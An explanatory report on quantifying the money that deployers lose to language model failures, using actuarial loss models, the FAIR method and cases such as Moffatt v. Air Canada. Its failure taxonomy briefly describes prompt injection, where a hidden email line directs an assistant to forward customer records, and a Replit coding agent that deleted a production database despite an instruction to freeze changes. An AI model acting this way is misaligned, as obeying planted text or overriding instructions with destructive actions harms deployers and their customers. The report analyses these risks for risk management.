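# Estimating what language model failures cost companies: loss frequency, severity and insurance pricing

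## Frequency, severity and the failures to be measured

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Companies use these models to answer customers, draft documents and write software, and increasingly to carry out whole tasks through other programs. A company that uses a model in its own product or operations is called a deployer. Deployers lose money when a model makes a mistake that somebody has to pay for. Estimating these losses is a young branch of risk analysis that takes most of its tools from cyber risk and insurance. Analysts try to estimate how much a deployer should expect to lose from a model in a year, and how much it could lose in a bad year.

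If a deployment's failures cost an average of $100,000 a year, they might cost about that much every year, or nothing for decades and then several million dollars.

### Three kinds of failure

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy and the airline had to honor it.

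Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the deployer's. When an assistant summarizes an email, for example, a hidden line in the email might instruct it to forward the customer list to a stranger.

The remaining kind of failure is damaging action by an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, such as by editing files, sending messages or making payments. This can happen without an attacker. In another case that Trout and colleagues list, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database (the live data a business runs on) after an instruction to freeze all changes.

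*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) separates information risk, which comes from what a system tells people, from action risk, which comes from what it does. Hallucinations are mostly information risk, because they usually cause a loss only when someone relies on the false statement. An agent's mistakes are action risk, and prompt injection can lead to either. When counting losses, though, it is better to classify them by cause than by outcome. If planted text makes an agent wipe a database, the loss counts as prompt injection, because its frequency depends on how often attackers try. Without a rule like this, the same loss can be counted twice.

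### From failures to money

Exposure is the quantity of activity that can produce losses, such as conversations, agent tasks or company-years. Insurers usually approximate it with revenue or company size. Trout and colleagues call these proxies crude because a firm that occasionally runs an internal summarizing tool may have the same revenue as one that runs many AI customer-service agents. They would rather meter model use directly.

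The choice of exposure can reverse a trend. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where several of the same authors work, built an index of incidents involving the most advanced models and an index of their use. From 2023 to 2025 incidents roughly doubled each year, but use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the whole period. The company considers the data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions, and it has an interest in AI looking insurable.

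The failure rate is the share of outputs, tasks or attack attempts in which the model does the wrong thing. Most failures probably cost nothing, because the customer ignores the wrong answer or an employee catches it. A loss event is an occurrence that does cost the company money, and loss-event frequency is the expected number of them in a period, usually a year. For a hallucinating chatbot the chain runs like this:

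loss-event frequency = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that cost money

Published tests of models tend to supply the middle term only.

Severity is the cost of one loss event to the company. A customer's harm counts only to the extent that it costs the company money through refunds, damages, legal fees or lost business. Expected annual loss, the average loss per year, equals frequency times average severity when the two are independent.

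Estimating frequency and severity separately can understate losses when the two rise together. Suppose half of a company's years bring 10 loss events at $10,000 each, and the other half bring 2 events at $1,000 each. The average annual loss is $51,000, but multiplying the average frequency of 6 by the average of the two severities, $5,500, gives only $33,000. Losses from AI agents may well follow this pattern, since Zhu argues that the degree of autonomy affects both how often claims arise and how large they are.

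### A random number of random losses

An average describes no particular year. To describe the whole range of years, actuaries treat the year's total as a sum in which both the number of terms and their sizes are random:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Here N is the number of loss events in the year, each X is the cost of one event, and S is the total, which is zero when N is zero. The textbook chapter *Chapter 7 Aggregate Loss Models* calls this the collective risk model. It assumes that the individual losses are independent draws from one severity distribution, and that their number is independent of their size. The mean is then

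E(S) = E(N) × E(X)

which is the expected annual loss again. The variance, which measures how widely years scatter around that mean, has two parts:

Var(S) = E(N) × Var(X) + Var(N) × E(X)²

One part comes from not knowing how large each loss will be, and the other from not knowing how many there will be.

The usual choice for N is the Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the expected count λ, and gives n events the probability e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!. It arises when there are very many chances for an event, each unlikely and independent of the others. In *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, Peters and Eian (2026) apply this reasoning to computers in a company network by adding up each machine's small probability of an incident and using the sum as λ, though they consider independence between machines unlikely. Conversations with one chatbot have the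 same problem, because a single bad update can cause failures in thousands of them in an afternoon. Failure counts will then vary more than a Poisson model allows.

With a Poisson count, the variance simplifies to λ × E(X²). Because the loss size is squared, rare large losses produce more variance than common small ones with the same expected annual loss. If every loss were ten times as large and a tenth as frequent, the expected annual loss would stay the same but the variance would grow tenfold.

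A loss exceedance curve shows the probability that a year's total losses exceed any given amount. Analysts usually build one by simulation. For each simulated year, they draw a number of events, draw a cost for each event and add up the costs. After thousands of simulated years, they sort the totals and calculate the share of years above each amount. A Casualty Actuarial Society paper, *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), illustrates this with ten simulated years of ten losses each. The worst year totals about 7,092 and the mildest about 1,833. Ten years are enough to show the method but far too few to estimate a one-in-200-year loss.

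### Two deployments with the same average

Consider two hypothetical deployments, with all figures invented.

A retailer's support chatbot handles 400,000 conversations a year. It states something false in 1% of them, and one false statement in 20 leads to a payout. That makes 200 loss events a year, each costing $500.

A software company's maintenance agent performs 10,000 tasks a year. Each task carries a two-in-a-million chance that the agent will permanently destroy production data, at a cost of $5 million. That makes 0.02 losses a year, or one every 50 years on average.

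| Hypothetical figures, per year | Support chatbot | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss events | 200 | 0.02 |
| Cost of each event | $500 | $5,000,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Standard deviation (Poisson count) | about $7,100 | about $707,000 |
| Chance of a year without losses | practically zero | 98% |
| One-in-200-year loss | about $119,000 | $5,000,000 |

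The last row gives the smallest amount that no more than one year in 200 exceeds.

The chatbot's loss exceedance curve stays close to 100% up to about $80,000, then falls steeply, passing 50% near $100,000, and is almost zero by $130,000. The agent's curve starts at 2% and stays there up to $5 million, then drops to about two in 10,000, the chance of two disasters in the same year. The curves cross near $115,000, and the agent is more likely than the chatbot to exceed any amount above that.

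These are aggregate curves, which cover everything lost in a year. Catastrophe modelers also draw occurrence curves, which cover only the year's largest single loss. The two curves are nearly the same for the agent, and *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* proves that this is true whenever a second event in the same year is very unlikely. They are very different for the chatbot, because no single loss exceeds $500. An insurance policy that pays only for individual losses above $10,000 would therefore pay the retailer nothing, no matter how much it lost in total that year.

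The retailer can budget $100,000 a year for the chatbot's losses, or perhaps $120,000, and see within months whether an improvement to the chatbot saves more than it costs. Insurance would do little for it, since the premium has to cover the same $100,000 plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The software company can't rely on a yearly budget, because setting aside $100,000 a year would take 50 years to cover one event, and the event may come in the first year. Its sensible choices are to reduce the worst-case loss, for instance by keeping backups that the agent has no permission to alter or delete, or to pay someone else to take on the risk.

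Suppose a policy has an annual deductible of $250,000, so the insurer pays only the part of a year's total losses above that amount. According to the *Aggregate Loss Guided Tutorials*, a set of actuarial exercises from the University of Wisconsin, the insurer's expected payment is the mean annual loss minus the mean of the annual loss capped at the deductible. That is $100,000 minus $4,950, or about $95,000, for the agent and practically zero for the chatbot.

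The insurer needs more than the expected payment, because it also has to survive bad years. Regulators typically base the capital it must hold on a one-in-200-year loss, and Trout and colleagues point out that, for a fixed expected loss, higher variance means a much larger buffer. Insured alone, the agent would require about 40 times as much capital as the chatbot. Pooling makes the business possible. A thousand such agents at unconnected companies would produce about 20 disasters a year, costing $100 million in total, with a standard deviation of about $22 million. The standard deviation falls from seven times the mean to less than a quarter of it, provided that one faulty model does not cause many of the agents to fail at once.

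### Scenarios and records

None of this arithmetic says where the inputs come from, and two traditions answer that differently.

FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, starts from a scenario describing one loss. The Open Group, an industry consortium, defines risk in its *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* standard as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The standard counts errors and failures as threats, so the method can cover hallucinations as well as hacking. The analyst names who bears the loss, what gets damaged and by what, and then splits frequency and magnitude into parts wherever the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Each part gets a range with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, wide enough that the analyst is 90% confident it contains the true figure. A simulation then turns the ranges into a loss exceedance curve. The Open Group's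 *Risk Analysis (O-RA)* illustrates the splitting by estimating how many plays Shakespeare wrote. Someone who knows the works might guess 20 to 40 outright, while someone who doesn't can multiply 10 to 30 productive years by one to three plays a year and get 10 to 90. The second range still contains the true number but is much wider. FAIR therefore needs a narrowly defined scenario and people who can give realistic ranges for its parts, with data wherever data exist. Peters and Eian object that it prescribes no complete procedure for obtaining those data or for choosing and checking the distributions.

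Actuaries start from past losses. In the simplest method, they divide the number of past claims by the exposure that produced them to get a frequency, fit a severity distribution to the amounts paid, and project both onto next year's exposure. They don't need to work out how a loss could happen. But the method needs many comparable deployments, a consistent record of both claims and exposure, and a next year that resembles the past ones. All of these conditions are hard to meet for language models. Zhu finds little public data on insured losses from agents and notes that even where records exist, the technology they cover keeps changing. According to Zhu, cyber insurance began in a similar position and developed using scenarios and stress tests before it had a long claims history.

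After one year, the hypothetical retailer has around 200 recorded losses, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 14% either way if the Poisson model holds. The hypothetical software company will probably have none after ten years, since its chance of a decade without a loss is 82%. If the true frequency were five times higher, that chance would still be 37%, so a decade without losses would barely help distinguish a $100,000 risk from a $500,000 one. The software company therefore has to build its estimate from a scenario, while the retailer can work from past losses as an actuary would. The retailer's method requires somebody to write the losses down, which The Open Group observes many organizations still don't do.

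## Loss events and their frequency in the FAIR model

To record its losses, a company needs a rule for distinguishing loss events from model errors, incidents and claims, which people often confuse. A model error is any wrong output or action. An incident is an error or attack that somebody notices and records because it caused or could have caused harm. A loss event costs the company money, and a claim is a demand for payment under an insurance policy.

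The hypothetical retailer's chatbot makes 4,000 false statements a year. Suppose customers complain about 600 of them, and 200 of those complaints each lead to a $500 payout. The retailer then has 4,000 errors, 600 incidents and 200 loss events. If its insurance covers only individual losses above $10,000, it has no claims, and an insurer with only claims data would conclude that the chatbot is harmless.

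Published work uses these terms differently. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the same 90 prompts repeatedly. The paper then multiplies the share of bad answers by the number of queries in a deployment and calls the product expected incidents. The strictest count includes only harmful answers, a wider one adds answers in which the model failed to refuse, and the widest adds gibberish. None of the three depends on cost, so they all count errors rather than loss events.

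The OECD monitors AI news and classes an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm. In *Chinese Autonomous AI 'Manus' Sparks Future Risk Questions* (2025), it classes worries about the agent Manus as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. Peters and Eian instead record a "cyber loss event" whenever a computer appears in a security incident, whether or not anybody lost money. Because these definitions differ, rates from the two sources are hardly comparable.

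### Three awkward cases

A wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually an error but not a loss. But if an employee spends ten minutes correcting it, the company has paid for that time, and lost productivity is a loss under FAIR. An analyst therefore needs to set a minimum loss, perhaps $100, and treat smaller costs as part of the ordinary expense of running the system.

Loss events are harder to count when a model tells an offensive joke. Brandon Sloane, a risk manager at Meta, raised this example at the 2023 conference of the FAIR Institute, a membership organization that promotes the method. According to the institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk*, Sloane asked, "Is this a loss event to every person who sees it?" and called this an open question for people who use FAIR. For a deployer's own losses, the answer depends on how the joke costs the company money.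 If a newspaper reports the joke and customers leave, that is one loss event, and the number of viewers affects its severity. If the company settles separately with each offended person, each settlement could count as a loss event. If nobody complains or leaves, there is no loss event, however many people saw the joke.

Suppose a retailer loads an outdated returns policy into the files its chatbot consults, and 1,000 customers get a wrong answer that costs the company $50 each. This could be counted as one event of $50,000 or 1,000 events of $50. If the mistake happens twice a year on average, the expected annual loss is $100,000 either way. Assuming Poisson counts, treating each outdated document as one event gives a standard deviation of about $71,000 and a 14% chance of a year without losses. Treating each wrong answer as an event gives a standard deviation of about $2,200 and practically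 no chance of a year without losses. Counting documents is right because the answers are not independent. The safest rule is to count causes and include the number of people affected in the severity. Insurance policies have their own wording for grouping losses, which may produce a different count.

### From threat to loss

Loss-event frequency and loss magnitude, the two halves of risk in FAIR, each split further. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Terminology 101* gives the first split on the frequency side as a product:

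loss-event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

Threat event frequency is how often something acts in a way that could cause a loss. Susceptibility is the probability that such an act causes a loss. Older texts call this probability vulnerability, a word that security engineers use for a flaw in software.

Suppose a company's assistant reads incoming email and can send messages, and an outsider plants a hidden instruction that makes it forward customer records. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), the current version of its standard, derives threat event frequency from contact frequency and probability of action. Contact frequency is how often attackers are in a position to act, which here means that they know about the assistant and can email it. Probability of action is the chance that they then try, which depends on what they expect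 to gain, how much effort the attack takes and how risky it looks.

Susceptibility also has two factors. Threat capability ranks attackers by skill, as a percentile of all attackers, and resistance strength rates the company's controls on the same scale. Controls rated between 70% and 90% should stop every attacker below the 70th percentile and none above the 90th. The Institute describes both measures as abstract rather than empirical, and an attacker's percentile would be hard to determine from server logs. Analysts can also enter susceptibility directly, without estimating either factor. For example, a company that has tested attacks on its own assistant can use the share that succeeded.

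On the other side of the tree, primary loss comes directly from the event, such as the cost of investigating it and taking the assistant offline. Secondary loss comes from the reactions of other people, including customers who leave and regulators who impose fines. It follows only some events, and it's often larger. So the average cost of an event is

primary loss + share of events with secondary loss × secondary loss

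The standard sorts the costs themselves into lost productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, reputation damage and lost competitive advantage.

### Putting ranges into a simulation

The reliability of ranges estimated by people depends on how well calibrated those people are. A person is calibrated if the ranges they call 90% certain contain the true value about 90% of the time, and people can practice this on questions with known answers. Analysts commonly use PERT to turn a range into a probability distribution. PERT is a smooth curve between a minimum and a maximum, with a mean of (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6. The FAIR Institute stresses that FAIR requires neither PERT nor expert guesses, and analysts may use any data or distribution that suits them.

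Here are hypothetical inputs for the email assistant:

| Hypothetical input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 2 | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Susceptibility | 5% | 10% | 27% | 12% |
| Primary loss | $10,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| Share of events with secondary loss | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Secondary loss | $50,000 | $150,000 | $550,000 | $200,000 |

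For the first simulated year, the program might draw 8 attacks and a susceptibility of 10%, which gives an expected 0.8 loss events. It then draws the number of loss events from a Poisson distribution with that mean and gets one. It draws a primary loss of $22,000 for that event, determines that the event also causes a secondary loss, and draws $140,000 for the secondary loss. The year's total is $162,000. About 47% of simulated years cost nothing.

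Over many thousands of simulated years, the average annual loss comes to 7 × 12% × ($25,000 + 20% × $200,000), or $54,600. If the inputs are independent, this average can be calculated by hand. The simulation is useful for the rest of the loss exceedance curve.

That curve combines chance variation from year to year with uncertainty about the inputs. The company should expect to lose about $281,000 a year if both frequency inputs are at their maximum, and $6,500 if both are at their minimum. Drawing new values for each simulated year mixes these cases in a single curve. An analyst who wants to know what better information would be worth should hold the inputs fixed, simulate many years, and then repeat with other inputs.

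### What FAIR-AIR supplies

The FAIR Institute has adapted the method to generative AI under the name FAIR-AIR. Jacqueline Lebo of the company Safe Security wrote the playbook, which the FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* summarizes. It lists five "vectors" through which the risk reaches a company:

- employees who use AI tools without the company's knowledge
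- a foundation model that the company builds itself
- a model that the company hosts
- a model that somebody else hosts for it
- attackers who use AI against it

These describe where the AI is rather than how it fails, so a hallucination could belong to any of the first four.

Recognizing the vectors is the first of five steps. The company then writes risk scenarios, quantifies them with FAIR, decides which to treat first, and compares the options for treating them. To quantify the scenarios, it needs its own data or industry data. The summary's only numerical result is an unsourced example, in which there is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. The expected annual loss in that example is $250,000.

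Later FAIR-AIR material is similar. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* describes hallucination as a "stochastic failure" and lists the kinds of cost it can lead to, but gives no frequencies. In *New Case Study in AI Risk Quantification*, Lebo and Wan apply the steps to a US regulator's case against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate consumer reviews. They do not calculate a loss.

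The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* estimates the annual loss from an agent that checks 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them its findings. The calculation assumes that 0.5% of the checks go wrong, through hallucination or prompt injection, and that each resulting email costs $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. The article arrives at an annual loss of $6 million to $12 million. It gives no source for the 0.5%, and it treats every bad email as a loss event. If only one bad email in a hundred led to a legal dispute, those losses would be a hundredth as large. FAIR-AIR provides terms and a sequence of steps for the analysis, but a company has to find the numbers itself.

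### AI value at risk

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) gives a full set of inputs for a scenario in which criminals tamper with the data behind a system that ranks people, so that it favors men over women.

| Input in Enríquez's example | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat events per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Threat capability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
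| Resistance strength | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Primary loss | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Share of events with secondary loss | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Secondary loss | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

Enríquez gives no source for these values and offers the example as a simple illustration. Simulating 1,000 years produces an average annual loss of $55,884. Multiplying the PERT means by hand gives about $55,970 if every threat event causes a loss.

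The two figures are so close because attackers this capable beat controls this weak more than 99% of the time. Enríquez includes the AI system's accuracy and robustness in resistance strength, so with these inputs, making the system even less accurate would hardly change the result.

Value at risk normally means a loss that only a small, stated share of years exceeds. Enríquez discards the best and worst tenths of the simulated years, then takes the 95th percentile of what remains, which is $81,589. This is lower than the 90th percentile of the full set, which Enríquez reports as $87,879. It is roughly the full set's 86th percentile, so a company that set aside this amount would fall short in about one year in seven, rather than the one in twenty that "95%" suggests.

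### A threat without an attacker

FAIR comes from computer security, where there is usually an attacker who decides to act and defeats a control. A chatbot's hallucination involves no such attacker, but FAIR also counts errors and failures as threats. In *FAIR Cyber Risk Analysis for AI Part 1*, Smilanich and Gust apply this broader definition to the Samsung employees who pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023. They treat a well-meaning insider as the threat and the code as the asset. They would estimate frequency from how often employees use such tools, and susceptibility from whether the company blocks the tools or trains its staff.

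For hallucinations, the simplest fix is to treat each use of the model as a threat event. The hypothetical retailer then has 400,000 threat events a year. The model makes a false statement in 1% of uses, and one in 20 of those statements leads to a payout, so susceptibility is 0.05%. This gives the same 200 loss events a year as before. The retailer can now get threat event frequency from a usage log, which is a better source than most FAIR analyses have.

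When FAIR is adapted to language model failures, threat capability and probability of action no longer mean anything, so the analyst can't use the lower branches of the tree. Susceptibility then has to cover the model's failures, the customer's trust in the answer and any checks by staff. Few experts could give a sensible range for something that happens once in 2,000 conversations, so the analyst should separately estimate the failure rate and the share of failures that cost money.

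Susceptibilities also become hard to compare. Another analyst might treat each false statement as the threat event and get 4,000 threat events with a susceptibility of 5%. The number of losses is the same, but the company looks a hundred times more susceptible.

Uses of a language model are also not independent. For the outdated returns policy, it makes more sense to treat loading the document as the threat event and let loss magnitude depend on how many customers get the wrong answer. Enríquez includes accuracy in resistance strength, but that doesn't solve the problem either. The threat in the worked example is still a group of criminals, so an inaccurate model costs money only when somebody attacks it.

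### Frequencies from operating data

Where good records exist, analysts can use them instead of expert ranges to estimate loss-event frequency. Peters and Eian built a framework for this called LEFSA and tested it on 12 weeks of security data from 110,924 computers at 23 organizations. They summarized each computer's behavior and configuration every week, then trained a statistical model to predict which computers would appear in a security incident the following week. Only 0.134% of about 950,000 weekly observations involved an incident.

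About 90% of the time, the model rated a computer that later had an incident as riskier than one that didn't. Its probabilities also matched the observed rates fairly well, which matters more for FAIR because the framework adds up the probabilities. The most useful predictor was whether the computer had been in an incident the week before. Training on all the organizations together generally worked better than training on each one alone, which suggests that companies could gain from pooling their records.

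The framework leaves out loss magnitude, and some of the recorded incidents may not have been real compromises. The incident totals also varied far more than they would have if the computers were independent, so simply summing probabilities would underestimate how often bad weeks occur.

A deployer with as many losses as the hypothetical retailer could try the same thing with conversation logs and refund records.

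### Chains of events

For losses as rare as the hypothetical software company's, an analyst can estimate the steps that lead to them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way of doing this in December 2025. They multiply how often something starts a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain follows, and the harm at the end. If every step has to happen, the probability of the chain is the product of the steps, each conditional on the ones before it. If several independent routes lead to the same harm, with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…

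The method was developed to estimate the damage that criminals using AI in cyberattacks do to their victims, but the arithmetic works equally well for a deployer's own losses. Suppose the hypothetical maintenance agent misunderstands one task in 1,000. In one in 50 of those cases it issues a command to delete production data, and in one in 10 of those, neither its permissions nor the backups prevent a permanent loss. That makes two permanent losses per million tasks, or 0.02 a year at 10,000 tasks a year. The company may go decades without a permanent loss, but it should see about ten misunderstood tasks every year, and it can test its backups at any time.

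Murray and colleagues get their probabilities from experts. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The group discusses the answers, and everyone estimates again. When the researchers fit a PERT curve to a quantity, they let the curve extend beyond the expert's limits, because stopping at those limits would treat a range the expert was only 90% sure of as certain.

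The process can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. As a check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one reviewer, and the result doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right. The researchers warn that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, very large losses, because its ranges describe uncertainty about the average harm, not the spread of individual harms.

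### Does splitting a guess improve it?

The main objection to FAIR is that breaking a large problem into small ones may not make the answer more accurate if the small answers are guesses. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), a post on a security blog, raised this objection soon after the method appeared. Whether splitting the problem helps depends on how the errors combine and how accurate a direct guess would have been. Suppose an estimate is the product of five guesses, each off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about five. If they are all in the same direction, it's off by a factor of 32.

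According to Murray and colleagues, splitting a step more finely produces narrower questions, which are easier to answer and to match with tests. But a list of specific routes to a loss will miss some, and two experts may imagine different mechanisms for the same step, so that their combined estimate matches nothing that could happen. Murray and colleagues avoid splitting a step when data on its overall outcome already exist. By that rule, a retailer that knows how many refunds its chatbot caused last year doesn't need to model why customers believe the chatbot.

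Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues (2022), in *MAGIC*, agree that expert inputs to FAIR are often subjective because data is lacking. They propose calculating the likelihood of an incident from questionnaires about a company's security and its attractiveness to attackers. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the formula that converts questionnaire scores into probabilities also needs checking against real incidents.

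FAIR's defenders reply that a guess needn't be arbitrary. A reader of TaoSecurity's *More Thoughts on FAIR* (2007) conceded in a comment that bad inputs give bad results, but asked why anyone serious would enter arbitrary numbers instead of their best estimates. The FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just Guessing?* adds that a good measurement shows how uncertain it is, for instance through ranges. A wide range that contains the true value is better than an exact figure that is wrong. *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says* reports that Jack Jones, who created FAIR, told banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy.

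The stronger defense of explicit numbers is that other people can check and revise them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the event-chain method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and published the results so that others could do this. Nine experts made estimates for one of the scenarios, and they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. More data on those quantities would therefore help most. The researchers nevertheless advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

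The FAIR Institute's article on a supplier-checking agent contains an error that such a check can catch. It multiplies 500 supplier checks a day by 0.5% and gets 2.5 bad emails a week, when the result should be 2.5 a day. That is about 900 a year, which would cost between $46 million and $228 million at the article's own cost per email, many times the published loss. Readers can find the mistake quickly because the article states its inputs. They could have missed it if the article had given only a rating of "high risk". Testing the 0.5% rate requires data, but not much. If the rate is right, a week's 3,500 supplier checks should produce about 17 bad emails.

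## From hallucination rates to hallucination losses

Even a confirmed failure rate for the supplier-checking agent would not show how many of its bad emails lead to a legal dispute. Hallucinations can far outnumber the losses they cause. Legal research is a good example because researchers have measured how often its tools are wrong and courts publish some of the consequences. Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents found in a legal database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading tools of this kind hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time.

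Suppose a law firm puts 20,000 questions a year to such a tool. Even at 17%, it would get 3,400 hallucinated answers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US court decisions since 2023 that dealt with hallucinated material and involved a lawyer. The firm's total for one year would be almost six times that count, which covers more than three years.

### What a hallucination rate measures

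Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so a correct answer with a bad citation still counted. The rule makes sense for lawyers, who have to cite their sources, but it would matter little to an airline passenger asking about baggage.

The unit of a hallucination rate matters as much as the definition of a hallucination. Suppose a model writes answers containing 20 factual statements, and each statement has an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that an answer contains at least one false statement is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. One tester could correctly report a hallucination rate of 1% per statement, and another 18% per answer, for the same model. Multiplying the number of answers by the rate per statement would understate the number of faulty answers by a factor of about 18.

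Test questions are also often harder than the ones customers ask. Researchers include difficult questions because a test that every model passes is not very informative, while a retailer's customers mostly want to know where their parcel is. Models have probably improved since the legal tests, too. A company would get a better estimate of its own chatbot's error rate by having staff check a random sample of real conversations against a written definition of an error, and they should also record how serious each error is.

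### From a million conversations to one claim

A false statement does harm only if it concerns something that matters, such as a price or a deadline, nobody notices the error, and somebody relies on it and ends up worse off. It leads to a claim only if that person then demands compensation from the company. "Claim" here does not mean a demand on an insurer.

Here is a hypothetical chatbot that handles a million conversations a year:

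| Hypothetical step | Share of the previous row | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | | 1,000,000 |
| The chatbot states something false | 1% | 10,000 |
| The error matters and nobody notices it | 10% | 1,000 |
| A customer relies on it and loses money | 5% | 50 |
| The customer makes a claim | 2% | 1 |

The 5% is the share of important, unnoticed errors that customers act on and suffer a loss from, so a survey asking customers whether they generally trust chatbots can't measure it.

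The hypothetical retailer's chatbot also states something false in 1% of conversations, but one in 20 of its false statements leads to a payout, while only one in 10,000 leads to a claim here. Two chatbots with the same test score can therefore differ by a factor of 500 in how often their errors cost money, perhaps because one company gives small refunds to anyone who complains and the other makes refunds hard to get.

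An analyst will rarely know these shares well. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each of the four lies within a factor of three of the value in the table, so that the 1% could be anything from 0.33% to 3%. Suppose also that the uncertainties are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each share follows a bell curve. Multiplying the shares adds their logarithms, and the widths of independent ranges combine through their squares:

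√(4 × (ln 3)²) = 2 ln 3 = ln 9

The number of claims is therefore uncertain by a factor of nine either way, with a 90% range from one claim every nine years to nine claims a year. If the analyst has been too optimistic about every share by the full factor of three, the true figure is 81 claims a year.

One claim a year is also only the median. The mean is about 2.4, because the high possibilities are much further from the median than the low ones. A company that multiplies its best estimates, gets one claim a year and budgets for that cost is likely to set aside too little.

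Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use scores from performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data" when setting prices. In this example, a test that measured the hallucination rate exactly would reduce the uncertainty only from a factor of nine to a factor of 6.7, because the other three shares would stay as uncertain as before. Counting the customers who lost money by relying on a false answer would reduce it to a factor of about three. A company can estimate that number by finding a sample of conversations with important errors and checking what those customers did next. An airline, for instance, can check whether they bought a ticket.

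The assumption of independence is doubtful. A plausible error is harder to notice than an absurd one, and customers are more likely to act on it. Improving the model could also raise the share of errors that go unnoticed, because customers may stop checking a chatbot that is nearly always right. Halving the number of errors would then reduce claims by less than half.

In addition to paying claims, the company may lose business from some of the 49 customers a year in the table who lose money and never ask for it back. It would have no record connecting that lost business to the chatbot.

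### Air Canada

The Air Canada case includes every step in the chain. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. The answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought two tickets at full fare.

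The legal test for negligent misrepresentation is close to the chain in the table. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that he reasonably relied on the statement, and that doing so caused him a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. Rivers rejected this and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Publishing the right answer elsewhere therefore may not prevent a loss.

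On 14 February 2024, Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The airline's full cost was higher, because its staff exchanged emails with Moffatt over several months and an employee represented it before the tribunal. That time may well have cost more than the award. No public count exists of other customers who got the same answer. If there were many, the award is the cost of one claim within a larger loss event.

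The case may not involve a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot could have been a scripted program containing the wrong text. The legal reasoning would apply equally to a language model, but the case is weak evidence about how often language models cause such losses.

### Wolf River Electric

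Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels in Minnesota, sued Google over a false statement that other people had read. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, Google's AI-written search summaries included a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit, and none of the sources Google cited mentioned Wolf River. The company sued in March 2025, after customers told it they had canceled because of what they found on Google.

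Wolf River's highest damages estimate is several hundred times the amount it has documented. The company has documented about $388,000 in canceled contracts, with customer names and correspondence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a letter in which the company put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. By June 2025 its estimate was $110 million to $210 million. The cancellations that PPC Land dates were all in March 2025, so they do little to support the figure for 2024. A canceled contract also costs the seller its profit on the job rather than the full price.

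Google's own loss is still unknown. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. At that point no court had ruled on whether Google owed Wolf River anything.

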